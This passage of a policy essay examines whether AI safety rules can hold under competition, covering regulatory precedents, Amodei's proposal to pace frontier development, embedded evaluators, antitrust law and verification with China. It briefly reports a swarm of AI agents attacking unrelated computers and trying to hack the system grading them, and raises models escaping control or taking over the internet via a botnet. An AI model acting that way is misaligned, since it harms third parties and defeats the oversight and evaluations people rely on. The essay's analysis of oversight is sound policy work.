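A delay in approving a drug harms a patient who needs it just as much whether or not another country already sells it, so the case for faster approval doesn't depend on a rival. The same is true of the argument that AI rules delay medical progress, which could be right even if China had no AI industry.

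### What made the difference

A regulator is better placed to resist pressure when companies need access to its market than when its country depends on them. Carmakers wanted to sell in California, and moving a factory abroad wouldn't have freed them from the state's rule. Banks, however, could threaten to take their business to another city, and London stood to lose jobs and tax revenue if they did.

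Inspectors could also measure exhaust with a standard test. Boeing's passengers and most of its customers couldn't inspect MCAS, and the FSA seldom asked whether a bank's whole strategy made sense. When outsiders can't see a safety cut, a company can save money without losing customers, at least until something goes wrong. The FDA is in a stronger position because companies must submit trial evidence before selling a drug, and the agency's staff examine it.

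AI has features of both groups. A government can make access to its market depend on safeguards, as California did with cars. But a model may cause a catastrophe even if the company never sells it, for example if someone steals it or it escapes control during internal use. No test for that danger is as reliable as an exhaust test. Frontier developers also know far more about their models than regulators do, and in this respect they resemble Boeing more than the carmakers.

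### Where the comparison with AI fails

The 737 MAX and the banking crisis show how competitive pressure can defeat a regulator, but they may give an exaggerated impression of how often concessions end badly, because official inquiries are held after disasters and not when a rule is relaxed without harm.

Boeing stood to lose orders and London stood to lose banks, but neither faced domination by a hostile state. If losing an AI race would lead to such domination, a government could justify taking risks that would be indefensible for an airliner. The missile gap involved a threat on that scale, but US officials had badly overestimated the Soviet missile force.

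These cases also make loosening AI standards look safer than it is, because governments could fix the problems afterward. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX after its second crash, and it stayed out of service for 20 months while engineers corrected it. Governments rescued the banks at enormous cost and then tightened the rules. AI regulators can't count on being able to correct problems after a failure, because nobody can recall a model's weights once they have been released openly, and some disasters could be irreversible.

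## Can safety rules hold when a rival does not follow them?

Rules on catastrophic AI risk have to work before the first disaster, while companies and countries are still competing. Most proposals for such rules try to make restraint less of a disadvantage, either by getting rivals to slow down at the same time or by keeping them far enough behind.

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement that now has 1,386 signatures. The signatories include Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. They warn that once AI automates AI research, its abilities may grow faster than people can understand or control them. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing such research.

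The signatories want the option to slow down because governments and companies may need time to strengthen security and oversight, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet. They concede much of the competitive threat argument, writing that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down by itself. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, added that pacing works only if it is international, and that a bad version could make things worse.

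Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress responded with *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They aren't sure that slowing down would do more good than harm, so they propose five tests for any policy adopted now. For example, a policy should do little harm if the danger turns out to be small, and it shouldn't systematically disadvantage more cautious developers or countries. A burdensome safety rule that binds only one side fails the second of these tests. If pacing AI development becomes necessary, they would have companies move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads existing AI faster, which would set a company back less than stopping altogether.

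### Amodei's plan

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow down, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. This incident, which involved the model-hosting company Hugging Face, did little damage, but Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

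He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to show the problems that researchers needed to study. Today's models do show them, and he believes that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". They check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
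2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Companies can take these steps out of order, but the evaluators make the other steps more credible, because companies have little reason to trust a rival's promise to slow down without a way to check it. Amodei cites the precedent of banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff.

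For the last step, Amodei describes four levels of international agreement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The table adds what each side would need to check.

| Agreement, from easiest to hardest | What each side would need to check |
|---|---|
| Ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons | Whether public models help with weapons, and whether the other state uses AI for them in secret |
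| Test models before release for risks such as cyberattacks, possibly through a global standards body | Whether each released model passed |
| Limit how fast AI may improve itself | What happens inside data centers before any release |
| Substantially limit the overall pace of AI development, or pause it | All large-scale development, open or secret |

Amodei thinks that each country would give up little strategic advantage by accepting a limit on self-improvement, because progress would still be fairly fast. He considers the agreement in the last row "unlikely", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*.

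In November, Amodei turned the domestic part of the plan into five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of training models and using them internally, as well as of releasing them. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and embedded evaluators would become compulsory. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), the authorities could block the training or use of a model if its abilities had passed set limits and its safeguards had not improved to match. Unlike a competitor clause, this condition depends only on the model and its safeguards.

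The remaining principle is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, reports that an agency could extend the wait and that Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait would give people time to study each model before it sped up the research further.

A federal law would bind all American companies, so none would be at a competitive disadvantage to the others. To keep China from catching up in the meantime, Amodei wants to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment, cut off remote access to data centers and act against distillation.

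The length of the wait matters. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) criticizes the 14 days that Anthropic has adopted for itself. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of fully automated research from some critical level of ability. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, while six of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months, which is close to the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

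Waits on that scale could use up America's lead over China, which Amodei puts at rarely more than six to 12 months. This could happen even if work with older models shortened the real delay, unless export controls widened the lead or China slowed down too.

### Who agreed, and what they have done since

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed the September essay. Altman promised that OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators too, and said it needn't wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Musk's support was more limited. He expected research to continue at the same speed, though companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would do little about the danger Amodei described, because a company can use a model to build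 its successor without releasing it.

On September 29, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord asks companies to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor to check them again, and put an independent board committee in charge of fixing problems. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. The four measures also concern how well a company controls its models, not how fast it develops them.

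Amodei welcomed the accord but warned that the public could be in danger if even one company broke its voluntary commitments. InfoCom reports that he wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and that companies would remain liable for harm even if they complied.

Anthropic has partly kept its promise on evaluators, who have begun work there. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, credits AI companies with letting evaluators in but says they withhold full employee-like access to protect their intellectual property. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution said in September that independent auditing would remain "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until companies made their commitments firm and public.

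Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, with more than 100 to follow. It will extend the six-week delay to its next training run if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart.

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. The releases show how little a general endorsement of pacing commits a company to. Google's support came with no agreed speed, so they don't prove that it broke a promise.

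### Would the rules mainly protect Anthropic?

David Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, a worry economists have long taken seriously. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* cites George Stigler's argument that an industry usually acquires the regulation that governs it. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) adds that large companies can absorb compliance costs and influence common standards more easily than newcomers. It also notes that OpenAI, where Amodei was research director, withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 over dangers that now look exaggerated.

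Some of Amodei's proposals don't fit this charge well. Anthropic's own waiting period applies only to models that advance the frontier, and if the law worked the same way, it would slow the leader and let followers catch up. Amodei's November essay also opposes letting federal law override stricter state laws or shield companies from lawsuits, both of which an established company looking for protection would usually want. But the draft bill Anthropic circulated in October was weaker on state law, so critics have reason to wait for the final text.

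The charge is stronger against letting companies set the standards together under an antitrust waiver, which is what Aidan Gomez objected to. Public rules that officials write and smaller companies can comment on would largely address that objection.

Sacks's accusation also leaves open whether the rules would work. A rule can benefit Anthropic and still prevent a catastrophe, and a false alarm over GPT-2 doesn't show that a far more capable model is safe. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI without addressing how to align the officials who could shut it down. Courts, published reasons and time limits on emergency orders could restrain those officials, but each would also give a company more ways to delay a justified order.

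### China's suspicions

The Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet, called the September essay an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

That reading is partly right, since Amodei openly wants to keep China behind. The New Indian Express notes that his essay has three paragraphs on chips but only one sentence on sharing data about AI incidents with Beijing. The newspaper applies the model by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, in which a leading country may pause while the follower races to overtake it. By its reading, the follower stops racing when it comes to see catastrophe as more damaging, not when it has fewer chips. Evidence about accidents might therefore do more to change Beijing's mind than another export ban.

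Supporters of export controls can answer that a country with a narrow lead can't safely wait for the Chinese government to change its position. Fist and colleagues think that a longer lead would give America more time and more to bargain with. But a longer lead helps in bargaining only if China can gain something from an agreement. Amodei wants to keep the controls in place during the talks, so China would have to accept limits on its AI while remaining short of chips.

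The easier agreements avoid much of this problem because they address threats to both China and the United States, such as a terrorist with a biological weapon. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauds. A hotline could give each government evidence that the other takes accidents seriously, though it doesn't limit anyone's AI.

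### Counting missiles and counting improvements

Amodei compares a limit on AI self-improvement to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. The New Indian Express replies that satellites could count missiles, but a data center training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. It adds that the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries couldn't reliably detect them.

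One response is to follow the treaty's example and limit something inspectors can see. Inspectors might count chips, check electricity use or ask for proof of what a group of chips has been computing. Counting chips is the easiest of these but the least informative about how fast AI is improving, since better algorithms can produce more progress from the same hardware. Amodei himself accepts that companies or countries might get around limits on inputs.

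Evaluators inside companies can see much more, including experiments that never lead to a released model. With full access, they could verify an agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic fairly well. China and the US are unlikely to give each other's inspectors that access, because the inspectors could learn how to copy the models. Fist and colleagues want the US to speed up work on verification methods for parties that don't trust each other. Such methods would have to confirm that a developer obeyed a limit without revealing its secrets.

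Two countries could accept imperfect verification if cheating for a month gained little and the other side would probably notice within that month. Once AI research is automated, though, a month of cheating could be worth years of ordinary progress. Governments would therefore find it easier to agree before then, while verification methods are still unfinished.

### Is slowing down enough?

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, no matter who built it. They therefore want governments to stop its development worldwide. They think a slower race would end the same way, and that there is no point in fearing that a rival will win it.

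Häggström makes a similar argument using the example of a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Slowing from 90 km/h to 50 isn't enough if the driver can't see the edge, and after reading the November essay, Häggström thought Amodei was offering to slow only to 85. In Congress, Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

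Amodei replies that developers can build AI safely if they take enough care, that its benefits are great, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe development was impossible. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks safe development is possible, or of how he would notice if he were wrong. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone, because the answer would show whether fear of China is what keeps Amodei from supporting a pause.

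The disagreement is mostly about alignment. Extra months are valuable if they give researchers time to solve it, but a slowdown only postpones the disaster if researchers are unlikely to find a method that works in that time. A halt would also require chip monitoring, inspectors and contacts with Beijing, so the first steps towards pacing could serve a halt too. The danger is that governments take those steps, feel they have dealt with the problem and go no further.

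### Can competitors legally agree to slow down?

American antitrust law could stop companies from making such an agreement. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal "per se", so companies can't defend them by pointing to their benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

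*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) applies these rules to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, if a model fails tests for dangerous abilities, its developer stops work on it, and other developers stop similar work until safeguards are ready. The legal risk depends on why the companies stop.

| Why the companies stop | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
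|---|---|
| Each decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure | Little, because they have made no agreement |
| They have a contract to pause together | Considerable, because a court may consider it illegal per se |
| Each has promised a shared auditor to pause if any company's model fails | Uncertain, though independent auditing and objective tests would help the companies' defense |
| A law or regulation requires it | None |

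Companies face the least legal risk when the government compels them to cooperate. Felstead thinks joint testing, incident reports and similar cooperation probably don't break antitrust law, but uncertainty can still deter companies. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and private plaintiffs can sue even when officials choose not to.

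Felstead proposes that Congress amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Under the act, courts judge joint research by the rule of reason, and participants can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. The act does not protect restrictions on output, so Felstead would add a narrow exception for safety pauses that are transparent, temporary, open to review and tied to specific dangers. Felstead also proposes that Congress let companies share information about dangerous models, as a 2015 law already does for cyberattacks.

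The agencies could act without Congress by publishing new guidelines with a safe harbor for safety research. Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance how it would view a particular agreement. Both options are quicker than legislation, but a new administration could change the policy, and neither fully protects companies from private lawsuits.

An exemption would let companies slow down together but wouldn't require them to, and a company that stayed out of the agreement could still take the others' customers. A legal requirement would solve both problems, but if the president vetoed it, Congress would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override the veto, as Wiblin points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*.

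### Making a standard harder to lower

Some features of a rule can make it harder to erode even while a rival remains outside it.

A fixed baseline stops a rival's dangerous release from making a company's own model look safer. In the earlier example of 40 releases, the final risk with a fixed baseline was about a ninth of what it was with a rising one. The idea is practical, since OpenAI already uses the tools of 2021 as a baseline for biological and chemical weapons in one of its frameworks. But a fixed baseline doesn't determine how much added risk is tolerable, and it can go out of date. A threshold fixed in computing power, for example, will miss a growing number of dangerous models as algorithms improve. Someone has to update such figures, and a company could use an update to bring its rivals' models back into the baseline.

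Regulators can also put the burden of proof on whoever wants to lower a standard. If a developer cited a rival but couldn't prove its case, the standard would stay as it was. The drug regulator Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market because the company had to convince her it was safe. But a burden of proof can also preserve a bad rule, as critics of slow drug approval argue, and it fails if the company decides when it applies. Boeing avoided the strictest checks on MCAS, flight-control software on the 737 MAX, by not classifying it as critical to safety.

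There is less evidence that public notice works. Anthropic announced its February 2026 rewrite openly, critics objected, and the company went ahead. Notice can speed up a race to the bottom if rivals take it as permission to relax their own standards. Notice would be more useful if companies gave it before they came under pressure. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud providers and agencies state in advance what they would do in a given emergency. A company could post a bond and lose the money if it then failed to act.

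Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate, but stopped contributing when they didn't know where the threshold for catastrophe was. Registered plans would at least remove some doubt about how others will respond. But companies would have an incentive to keep their plans vague, and a bond would have to be enormous to matter to a company worth more than a trillion dollars. Mengesha describes Anthropic's old competitor clause as a transparent, conditional plan of the right type, but says it relaxed the company's commitments.

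An independent regulator could judge the company's evidence and reject a framework that was too weak, which would address Mowshowitz's worry that developers could game compulsory risk reports. Examples from other industries partly support this. American drug reviewers examine trial data before a drug goes on sale, whereas Boeing's own employees did much of the checking on the 737 MAX. British banks also had outside supervisors, but political pressure weakened their oversight. So a regulator needs enough expert staff, access to unreleased models, and a mandate that puts safety above competitiveness. Mengesha suggests an independent technical panel with rotating members to make regulatory capture harder.

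Rules can also be designed to tighten automatically when rivals adopt them. A country might require a short wait before a new model helps to build its successor, and a longer wait once other countries adopt the same rule. Each country would then benefit directly from joining, because its rivals would have to slow down further. This suits governments that would hold back if they could count on others to do the same, as in the models where both racing and restraint are stable. Companies already sometimes raise their standards to match a rival's. OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators soon after Anthropic did, and Amodei says that rivals take an interest in a safety practice once recruits cite it as their reason for choosing Anthropic.

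The weak point is the condition that triggers the higher duty. If every rival has to join first, the least careful one can keep the standard low for everybody, as can happen under Anthropic's own commitment to match its competitors. The higher duty could instead start once developers who together control most of the world's advanced chips have joined, so that a small holdout couldn't block it. Someone would still have to verify that they had joined. The duty also shouldn't fall below its starting level if a rival leaves, because that would let developers lower their standards in response to a competitor, as a competitor clause does.
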